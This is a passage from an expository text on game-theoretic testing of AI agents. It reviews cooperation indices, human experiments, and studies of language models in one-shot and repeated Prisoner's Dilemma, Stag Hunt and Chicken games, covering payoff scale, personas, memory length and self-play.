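The standard table gives K = (3 − 1)/(4 − 0) = 1/2. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) writes the same index as V/(V + G + F), where G is greed, F is fear and V, the value of exchange, is what each player gains when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection. K falls from near 1 toward 0 as greed and fear grow relative to V.

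The index K makes sense for players who care somewhat about each other. With T=10, R=9, P=1 and S=0, greed and fear are still 1 but K is 0.8. A player then cooperates if it gives the other's payoff more than a ninth of the weight it gives its own, compared with a third in the standard table.

However, K doesn't separate the two reasons for defecting, greed and fear. Changing the standard T and S to 4.5 and 0.5 gives a greed of 1.5 and a fear of 0.5. Changing them to 3.5 and −0.5 gives a greed of 0.5 and a fear of 1.5. K is 1/2 in both games. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that several studies have found different rates of cooperation in games with the same K.

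### How people respond to the payoffs

People often cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and how often they do so depends partly on the payoffs. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) combined data from 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants in total. She measured risk as (P − S)/P and temptation as (T − R)/T, which correspond to fear and greed. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation did so for games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that policymakers would probably achieve more by reducing the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

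Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in her data that people had played once or against randomly changing partners. Seven did not have the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two of those were games of Chicken, with S above P. Without these seven, the estimated effect of risk fell by almost half. Another 30 games failed the condition 2R > T + S. In the remaining 36, neither risk nor temptation had a statistically significant effect, although with so few games a real effect could have gone undetected.

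They then ran their own experiments with eight games. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. They chose S to make the risk index either 0.55 or 0.90. In the first study, students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon's job platform Mechanical Turk played all eight games without learning any results in between. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives the average cooperation rate across the four games at each value of T, P and the risk index.

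| Change | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection pays less (P from 400 to 200) | 32% to 42% | 46% to 52% | 52% to 59% |
| Exploiting a cooperator pays more (T from 600 to 800) | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| Cooperating is riskier (S lower) | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |

The gain from mutual cooperation was the only factor that mattered in all three groups. Temptation reduced cooperation when people saw several games and could compare them, but not when they saw one. If agents resemble people in this respect, showing an agent several payoff tables in one conversation could exaggerate its sensitivity to them.

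The finding that risk made no difference is less convincing, because going from low to high risk lowered S by only 70 or 140 points, while T and P each changed by 200. Kitts and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, since several studies found that people respond more to greed than to fear and others found that either can undermine cooperation.

To separate these effects, a tester can vary T, which affects only greed, or S, which affects only fear. Changing R or P always changes two differences at once. Raising P, for example, increases fear and reduces the gain from mutual cooperation. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) gave people eleven games that differed only in P and found less cooperation as P rose, but as Gächter and colleagues point out, either change could explain the drop.

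In laboratory Stag Hunts, players' choices depend on the size of the payoff differences as well as the threshold. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three games in which hunting stag was the better choice only if the other player was more than 80% likely to do the same. In every game, stag earned 45 points with company and 0 alone. Hare earned 35 against a stag hunter and 40 against a hare hunter in one game, and 42 and 12 in another. Against a player equally likely to choose either, stag earned an average of 15 points less than hare in the first game and 4.5 less in the second. Groups that played repeatedly were more likely to settle on hare when the worse choice lost them more points.

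The two games also differ in how safe hare is, since its payoff varies by 5 points in one and by 30 in the other. A follow-up experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, varied the payoff lost by a wrong choice separately from the relative riskiness of the two moves. Increasing the loss had no effect when relative riskiness stayed the same. Making hare safer compared with stag, with the loss held constant, sharply increased the number of people who chose hare. A test should therefore report all four payoffs, not just the threshold.

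In *The Game of Chicken* (1966), Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of people play Chicken repeatedly with different payoffs for mutual defection, the crash. Players swerved more often when the payoff for crashing was lower. This agrees with the mixed equilibrium, though people who meet repeatedly can also threaten and punish each other.

Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman tested the equilibrium more directly in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011). Their players earned points continuously for 120 seconds in a Hawk–Dove game. When each player faced everyone else in a single group, the share of each move came close to the mixed equilibrium. When players were split into two groups that faced only each other, play moved towards one group yielding and the other not. The same payoffs can produce either kind of equilibrium, depending on how players are matched.

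### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff in the standard Stag Hunt by ten leaves the threshold at 1/2, because cooperating now averages 40q and defecting 10 + 20q. The same scaling doesn't change the equilibria of any of the three games, or the K-index. It therefore gives a player that maximises its expected payoff no reason to play differently.

A player that makes mistakes may cooperate less in a single Prisoner's Dilemma when all the payoffs are scaled up. Under one common model of noisy choice, a player that gains 1 by defecting does so about 73% of the time. If the payoffs are 100 times smaller, it defects about half the time, and if they are ten times larger, it almost always defects. It never cooperates more than half the time, whatever the scale.

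The size of the stakes generally seems to have only a modest effect on people. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the effect usually goes in one direction within a game and is clearest when the stakes are large compared with income.

The researchers then ran the test on five commercial language models. Each model played a copy of itself in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents knew the number of rounds in advance. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, with 0 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. Han and colleagues multiplied all four by each of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and gave each agent a one-line persona, "You are cooperative"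 or "You are selfish". They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

| Model | Cooperation at ×0.01 | at ×1 | at ×1,000 | Lowest and highest across all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37% to 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44% to 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68% to 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40% to 49% |
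| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27% to 91% |

All five models changed their behaviour with the scale of the payoffs. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rate would be above zero by chance alone, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The real gap was significantly larger for every model. It was small for Claude (8 percentage points) and Qwen (10 points), but 64 points for Grok. The largest changes came at or below the original scale, and above it the models had no common pattern.

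Noisy choice doesn't explain the results. A player that makes mistakes should cooperate less as the penalties grow, but GPT and Grok cooperated much more. Averaging the models would be misleading because some cooperated more while others cooperated less. The average across all five varied by only 15 points, although the typical model varied by 25.

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models when the penalties were multiplied by 0.01 and the most cooperative when they were multiplied by 1,000. A ranking from a single payoff table may therefore depend on the scale its designer chose.

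#### Scale, personas and languages

Claude's overall cooperation rate barely changed across the payoff scales, but its response to the personas reversed. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, it cooperated 22 points less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish. At the larger scales, it cooperated 21 points more. Gemini's response reversed in the same way. GPT also cooperated more under the selfish persona at small scales, but at larger ones the persona made almost no difference.

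Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when told to be selfish and 7% when told to be cooperative. Han and colleagues think the story in the prompt may be the cause. It describes a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" could mean helping the police, which in this game is defection. If Qwen read the word that way, it may have been following its instructions.

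Rates varied most across the scales in English for four of the five models, and Grok's rate in English varied by 86 points. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, varied by only 8 points in Arabic. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts are contradictory. They describe the payoffs as penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward.

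This contradiction could reverse the game. If an agent treats the penalties as rewards, exploiting a cooperator gives it 0, cooperating with a cooperator gives 2, mutual defection gives 6 and cooperating with a defector gives 10. The move counted as cooperation is then dominant, but both players would do better if neither chose it. That makes it the defecting move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a purely selfish agent would get a perfect score for cooperation. The wording was the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why behaviour changed with scale in Arabic or Chinese, but it makes the cooperation rates in those languages hard to interpret.

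*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, used the same numbers and move labels but described the numbers as rewards, so the labels are the wrong way round. A tester can catch this kind of mistake by working out the best responses from the exact prompt the agent will see.

#### Possible causes and a control

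Han and colleagues list four possible causes for the effect of scale, but their experiment can't separate them. The story and persona may matter relatively more when the penalties are tiny, because they stay the same while the numbers change. Models may process decimals below 1 differently from whole numbers. The companies' training may have shaped how each model responds to instructions. Finally, the models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to high stakes. The experiment also had no version that described the outcomes only in words, so it can't show how the models would have behaved without numbers.

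These results also matter to testers who aren't studying scale. If GPT-5.4 Nano cooperates 10 points less after a tester raises P, it could be reacting to the different digits rather than the incentive, because its cooperation varied by 24 points in Han and colleagues' games even though the incentives stayed the same. The tester can check by running each payoff table at several scales. If the drop appears at every scale and is larger than the differences between scales, the agent is probably responding to the incentive and not just to the digits.

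## Playing once or many times

The best responses above are for agents that meet only once. Two agents that share a quota this hour may share it again the next, and then each can respond to the other's defection by defecting in a later round. The payoffs in each round stay the same, but each player now has far more than two options because it chooses a strategy, a rule that determines its move in each round based on the earlier rounds.

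### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is the easiest strategy to analyse. It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If each round has a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, of being followed by another, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five when δ = 0.8.

Consider a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose partner uses grim trigger. If the player always cooperates, it gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). If it defects in the first round, it gets T once. From then on the partner defects, so the player can get at most P in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

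R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. If the chance of another round is at least 1/3, two players using grim trigger are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the condition, because the expected number of rounds still to come is the same in every round the game reaches.

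S does not appear in the formula because a player deciding whether to exploit a cooperator never receives it. S does matter to a player who is unsure what its partner will do.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a Stag Hunt

Skyrms argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt when the players expect to meet again, as the standard payoffs illustrate. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, with δ = 0.8. Two grim-trigger players earn 3 a round for an average of five rounds, or 15 each. Two players who always defect earn 5 each. If a grim-trigger player meets one who always defects, the grim-trigger player gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 4. Both then get 1 in each of the four later rounds, for totals of 4 and 8.

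| δ = 0.8 | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 8 |
| **Always defect** | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

Grim trigger is the better reply to grim trigger, earning 15 rather than 8, while defecting is the better reply to a permanent defector, earning 5 rather than 4. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a Stag Hunt, and the threshold formula for that game applies. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger earns 1 less against a defector and 7 more against another grim trigger player, so it is the better choice once a player thinks its partner is at least 1/8 likely to be using it too.

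| δ | Average rounds | Both use grim trigger | Grim trigger against a defector | Defecting against grim trigger | Both defect | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 3/4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 99 | 103 | 100 | 1/198 |

The loss from trusting a defector is always 1, because grim trigger stops cooperating after its partner's first defection. The gain from finding a cooperative partner grows with the length of the game, so the confidence a player needs in its partner falls quickly. At δ = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 1/3, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but a player has to be 75% sure that its partner will cooperate, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. Making agents meet more often is therefore a remedy in itself, and the CoopEval benchmark compares it with contracts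 and reputation.

The tables include only two strategies. Always defecting is an equilibrium at any δ, and when δ is high enough there are countless others, including some in which one player gets more than its partner. So, unlike in a single game, mutual defection in a log at δ = 0.8 could be a coordination failure between two agents that would both have cooperated with a partner they trusted.

### A known last round

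A player can retaliate only if there is a later round. Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so that round is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect in all ten.

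*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the proof for a simpler case, the donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. Helping in the last round lowers the donor's payoff and brings nothing back. If players defect in all later rounds whatever happens earlier, helping in any earlier round brings nothing back either.

Two players who follow this argument for ten rounds get 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would each get by cooperating. The argument holds only if each player expects the other to follow it too. Against a partner that uses grim trigger to the end, defecting from the start earns 4 + 9 = 13, cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the tenth earns 31. An agent that defects only in the last round may therefore have understood the argument but judged that its partner would not follow it.

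Of the three standard games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels in this way. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in the last round, so knowing when the game ends gives nobody a reason to defect. In Chicken, both drivers could swerve for eight rounds and then take turns going straight in the last two, earning 5 points each from those two rounds. A driver who goes straight earlier gains 1 point immediately. But if the other driver then goes straight for the rest of the game, the first can do no better than swerve for 1 point a round, and so gets 2 points from the last two rounds instead of 5.

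### Choosing how the game ends

A tester has to decide how the game will end and what to tell the agents. If the number of rounds is fixed and announced, the last round shows whether an agent cooperates when nobody can punish it. But cooperation in that round is hard to interpret, because the agent may value its partner's points or may not have looked ahead. If the game ends at random and the agents are told the probability δ of another round, cooperation can be in an agent's own interest, and the tester can calculate how much trust it requires.

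Running games with both random endings and fixed lengths isolates the effect of the prospect of future rounds, provided the average lengths match. A game with δ = 0.8, for example, should be compared with a fixed game of five rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a 2025 study of people and language models, used sessions with a stated chance of continuing and sessions with a fixed number of rounds. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also ran both, but their fixed games had 50 rounds, while their random games had a 5% chance of ending after each round and so averaged only 20. Any difference between the two could therefore come from the length.

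Random endings make games differ in length. At δ = 0.8, one game in five stops after the first round and about 13% reach a tenth. A tester can draw the lengths in advance and use the same ones for every model, so no model gets longer games by luck. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes another solution, in which every game lasts at least 200 rounds and each further round happens with probability 0.75. This produces a long record, but a defection in round one can be punished for 199 guaranteed rounds, so early cooperation shows little about how agents respond to a δ of 0.75.

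Some testers don't tell players when the game will end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played 30 rounds knowing only that there was a good chance of another. A player's best strategy then depends on its own guess about δ, the probability of another round, and the tester doesn't know that guess. Hiding the end can also lead testers to score play against the wrong benchmark. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), all games ran for 15 rounds, and the players saw the current round number but not when the game would end. The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid responses through round 15. The first version of the study scored this against backward induction, which assumes that players know which round is last. The revised version withdraws the comparison, since conditional cooperation can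 be an equilibrium when the end is unknown.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament to find which strategy does best against a mixed field. Game theorists submitted 14 programs, and each program played 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, which had 62 entries from people who knew the result of the first. Games in the second tournament ended at random, so no one could plan a last-round defection.

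Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single game, because it defects only in reply to a defection and so never exploits the other player more often than it is exploited. It won on average because it reached steady cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs kept defecting against each other. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, list three traits of strategies that do well against a wide variety of opponents. These strategies are nice (they don't defect first), they retaliate at once, and they forgive an opponent that returns to cooperating.

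Tit-for-tat's result depends on the other entrants. If every other entrant had always defected, tit-for-tat would have come last, because it would have lost a point against each of them in the first round. Axelrod tested this by letting successful entries spread through a simulated population.

### What one mistake does

Tit-for-tat can do badly when players make mistakes. Suppose A and B both use it and have been cooperating, and A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then keep swapping roles each round, and each averages 2 points a round instead of 3.

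When one mistake has left two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting, a second mistake can restore cooperation or lead to steady mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, the two players spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns. They average 2 points a round, the same as two players who choose at random, however rare the mistakes are.

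| Strategy both players use | Round of A's mistake | Next round | Round after that | Long-run payoff without further mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | C, D | D, D | 1 a round |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | 2 a round |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B forgives at once | D, C | C, C | C, C | 3 a round |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | 3 a round |

Generous tit-for-tat copies cooperation but sometimes answers a defection with cooperation. If it forgives with probability g, a player who always defects gets 4 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3g. A cooperator gets 3, so in a long game always defecting is worse than cooperating as long as g is less than 2/3.

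Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if the move earned T or R and switches otherwise. After A's mistake, A has earned 4 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperating. But the strategy is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. Against a player who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages half a point a round, while the defector averages 2.5.

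Mistakes are a realistic part of any test with AI agents. For example, a reply can arrive in the wrong format, and the software may record it as a defection. Testers who discard such replies don't see how an agent recovers from the mistake.

### How people play repeated games

Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) tested how the possibility of playing again affects cooperation. Some participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which chance decided after each round whether the game continued, while a control group played a fixed number of rounds. The possibility of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, closely matching the theory.

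The equilibrium condition is a poor guide to how much people will cooperate, though. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that as people gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels in games where it could not be an equilibrium. When it could be one, it sometimes prevailed, but only under stricter conditions, and even making cooperation risk-dominant was not always enough.

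Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) combined data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. People were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but high rates appeared only when cooperating was worthwhile even for someone quite unsure that their partner would do the same. We would therefore expect much more cooperation in the standard table at δ = 0.8, where cooperating requires a trust of 1/8, than at δ = 0.4, where it requires 3/4, although grim trigger is an equilibrium at both.

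*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one to study games with a known end. People cooperated in the early rounds, although backward induction predicts defection throughout, and how often they did so depended on the payoffs and the length of the game. With experience, they came to cooperate until a certain round and defect afterwards. As they played more games, that round slowly moved earlier, towards what backward induction predicts. A tester who compares language models with people should report how experienced the people were, because experience changes how people play.

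### Language models in ten-round games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested five models on 144 two-move games. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Every model played every other and a copy of itself for ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The moves were neutrally named J and F. The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had made the moves that suited it best.

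| Family of games | Lowest and highest score of the five models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Win–win: the same outcome is best for both | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma family | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Unfair: one player can always win | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cyclic: no stable pair of moves | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Biased: players should match but prefer different moves | 0.63 to 0.80 | 0.80 |
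| Second best: both do better by accepting their second choice | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.76 |

The models could earn their high scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma family without cooperating. In the main example, with T=10, R=8, P=5 and S=0, a model scores 1.0 if it defects against a cooperator in every round, and 0.8 if both players always cooperate. Llama 2 and one of the older OpenAI models never defected in that game, even against a player who always did. Claude 2 defected in at least 80% of rounds whoever its partner was.

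GPT-4 cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, it defected in all nine remaining rounds. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but the program never retaliated, so those nine defections earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with 72 if it had returned to cooperation straight away. A tit-for-tat player would be a better test of forgiveness, because continuing to defect against it would lower GPT-4's score. GPT-4 began cooperating again after the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, which is some evidence that it had been reacting to the first defection.

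GPT-4 did much worse in Battle of the Sexes. The two players got 10 and 7 points if both chose J, 7 and 10 if both chose F, and nothing if they chose differently. People often settle this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so it matched the program only half the time and earned 50 points over ten rounds. Taking turns would have earned it 85.

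GPT-4 failed even though, when asked, it could correctly predict the other player's alternation from round five onwards. When it had to predict the other player's move before each of its own, it began to take turns from round five. In a follow-up experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, with or without this extra step. The step raised people's scores in Battle of the Sexes but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it slightly increased mutual cooperation.

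### The last round in newer models

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played the last round the same way as earlier ones, and that varying the chance of continuing did not change its behaviour. People usually cooperate more when future rounds are likely. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports tests of smaller models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cooperated more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end, but none of the models reasoned backwards from the last round.

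Larger recent models do react to the last round, but in very different ways. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play a range of games against each other and against fixed strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The figures below cover all the ten-round cooperation games.

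| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Rounds 2 to 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | declines | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | stays above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% | below 3% |

According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern earned 31 points against grim trigger in the standard table, which suggests that it takes the end into account and expects its partner to retaliate until then. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but notes that his design can't rule out that Claude doesn't apply backward induction to these choices. A version with a random end could help distinguish these explanations. If Claude cooperated much more in round ten when the game might continue, the announced end would explain part of the decline.

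### A hundred rounds against random opponents

Fontana and colleagues argued that ten rounds are too few for a model to work out what its opponent is doing. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times. The opponent cooperated with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. During practice games, they asked the models about the rules, past moves and current scores, and the models answered most questions with 80% to 100% accuracy. An early version of the prompt left out the running totals, and Llama 2 struggled to add them up.

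Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it almost always cooperated too. Llama 2 rarely cooperated when the opponent cooperated less than 40% of the time, and switched to cooperating when the opponent's rate was between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and did not fully cooperate even with an opponent that always did. None of the models was nice, retaliatory and forgiving all at once against any opponent.

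Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as typical human players. The comparison is loose, because the models faced random opponents, which don't react to what the other player does, while the people in the experiments the researchers cite played other people, who could retaliate. Defecting against a random opponent scores higher in every round, just as in a single game, so repeating the game never makes cooperation the better choice. Still, the models tended to return the treatment they received, even when they gained nothing by it.

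Singh and colleagues tested language models against opponents that react, in a tournament with 240 strategies from Axelrod's contests and later work. They report that the models did as well as or better than the best of these strategies. Their claims about how quickly models adapt are less reliable. They write in one place that the models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed its strategy, and in another that the models adapted faster. Only ten people took part.

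### How much history to show

A model that plays many rounds usually sees the record of earlier moves in its prompt, and the tester decides how much of the record to include. Fontana and colleagues found that this choice affected how Llama 2 played against an opponent that always defected. The model learned to defect within about ten rounds. If the prompt contained the whole history, it then gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds. The researchers used the ten-round window for the rest of their experiments.

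In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds that agents could see from 0 to 80 and ran each setting three times. Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, in which a player hands over money that its partner may or may not share. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and asked the models to maximize their long-term reward. They report that cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as the agents saw more past rounds.

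In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, the effect was confined to two models.

| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3% to 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 96% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

An agent with no record of past rounds can't tell whether its partner has defected, so it can't punish defection, and repetition gives it no reason to cooperate. Remembering a single round was enough for all seven models to cooperate almost completely. Cooperation fell with longer histories mostly in the other games. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 10% when it saw eighty.

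The figure of 18 exaggerates how widespread the effect was, because it includes every combination that did not stay at 95% or above. One of these is Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell only from 38% with two rounds shown to 35% with eighty. The length of the games is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say they lasted 500 rounds, but also that after each round the game continued with a probability of 0.99, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Under that rule, a game would last about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than 1% would reach the maximum.

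The researchers' explanation is that an occasional defection provokes another, and a long record keeps both in view for many rounds. This is similar to what happens after one mistake between two strict players. To test whether the length of the record or its content caused the decline, they kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so the content caused much of the decline.

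Removing the reasoning that models wrote before each move often helped too. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds shown, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it. But removing reasoning made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 80 rounds shown, it earned about 114 points a round with reasoning and 117 without. Steady cooperation would have earned 200 and mutual defection 100.

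A longer record of past play made Llama 2 too cooperative with an opponent that always defected, and made GPT-OSS-20B defect against a copy of itself. A single adjustment therefore can't correct for the record's length, so a tester has to run the game with records of several lengths, including the length the deployed agents will have.

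## Choosing who plays whom

An agent's score depends on its opponent as well as its own moves. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that always cooperates earns 3 points a round against another cooperator and nothing against a defector. Testers can choose from four main kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | What the test can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model (self-play) | What happens when one model runs on both sides | How the model fares with players that reason differently |
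| A different model (cross-play) | Whether two models' habits fit together | Which model caused a failure |
| A fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat | Whether the model exploits, retaliates or forgives | How the model and an adapting partner would change each other |
| A person | How people treat the agent and how it treats them | Rare events, because people play few games |

Self-play, in which each model plays only copies of itself, is the easiest setup to run. Han and colleagues used it while varying the payoff scale, and Liu and colleagues used it while varying the number of past rounds shown.

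### What self-play hides

Two copies of a model that read the same prompt tend to make the same move. If each copy cooperates with probability p, independently of the other, they make different moves with probability 2p(1 − p). This happens in 9.5% of games at p = 0.95, and never if p is 0 or 1. Two different models can make different moves in every game, if one always cooperates and the other always defects.

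Suppose model A always hunts stag and model B always hunts hare in the standard Stag Hunt.

| Pairing | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| A with a copy of A | 4 and 4 |
| B with a copy of B | 1 and 1 |
| A with B | 0 for A, 3 for B |

The self-play tests never pair A with B, so they don't show that A gets nothing against B. A's self-play score of 4 also overstates how well it does against a mix of agents. If half the agents it meets run A and half run B, it averages 2, the same as B.

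In Chicken, self-play can make a model look worse than it is. Both pure equilibria require the drivers to make different moves, so two copies that always make the same move can't reach either. A model that always goes straight crashes into its copy and scores 0, but scores 4 against any driver that swerves.

In repeated games, self-play can hide how a model responds to defection. If neither copy makes a mistake, two copies cooperate in every round whether they both use tit-for-tat, both use grim trigger or both always cooperate. The three logs are identical, but a permanent defector would earn 4 a round from the model that always cooperates. From the other two, it would earn 4 in the first round and 1 a round after that.

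In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran every player in a tournament on the same small open model to isolate that model's tendencies. With two of the three models they tried, agents cooperated most when they played repeatedly against everyone and also belonged to competing teams. This held even in the first round of a match, when the prompt described the opponent as unknown. But the opponent always ran on the same model, so the result doesn't show how the agents would treat strangers that run on other models.

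Self-play is the right test if the deployed agents will also run on one model; otherwise a tester needs cross-play as well. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that the same model family already often powers both sides of an interaction. Nine models make 9 self-play and 36 cross-play pairings, and the tester should report each pairing's results separately, because an average could hide a pair like A and B.

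### The case for cooperating with a copy

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a player facing a copy of itself should cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent knows that the other player runs the same model on the same prompt, with no randomness, so both will make the same choice. Either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each, so the agent does better by cooperating. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

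The argument extends to players that are only similar. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, and otherwise does what it would have done anyway, which is to cooperate with probability p. The expected payoffs in the standard table are:

- Cooperating: 3s + (1 − s)3p
- Defecting: s + (1 − s)(1 + 3p), which equals 1 + (1 − s)3p

Cooperating is better by 3s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if s is above 1/3, whatever p is.

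The objection is that defecting still dominates. Neither player sees the other's choice, so the agent's move can't affect the copy's, and the agent gains 1 point by defecting whatever the copy does. On this view, the agent's similarity to the copy is only evidence of what the copy will do.

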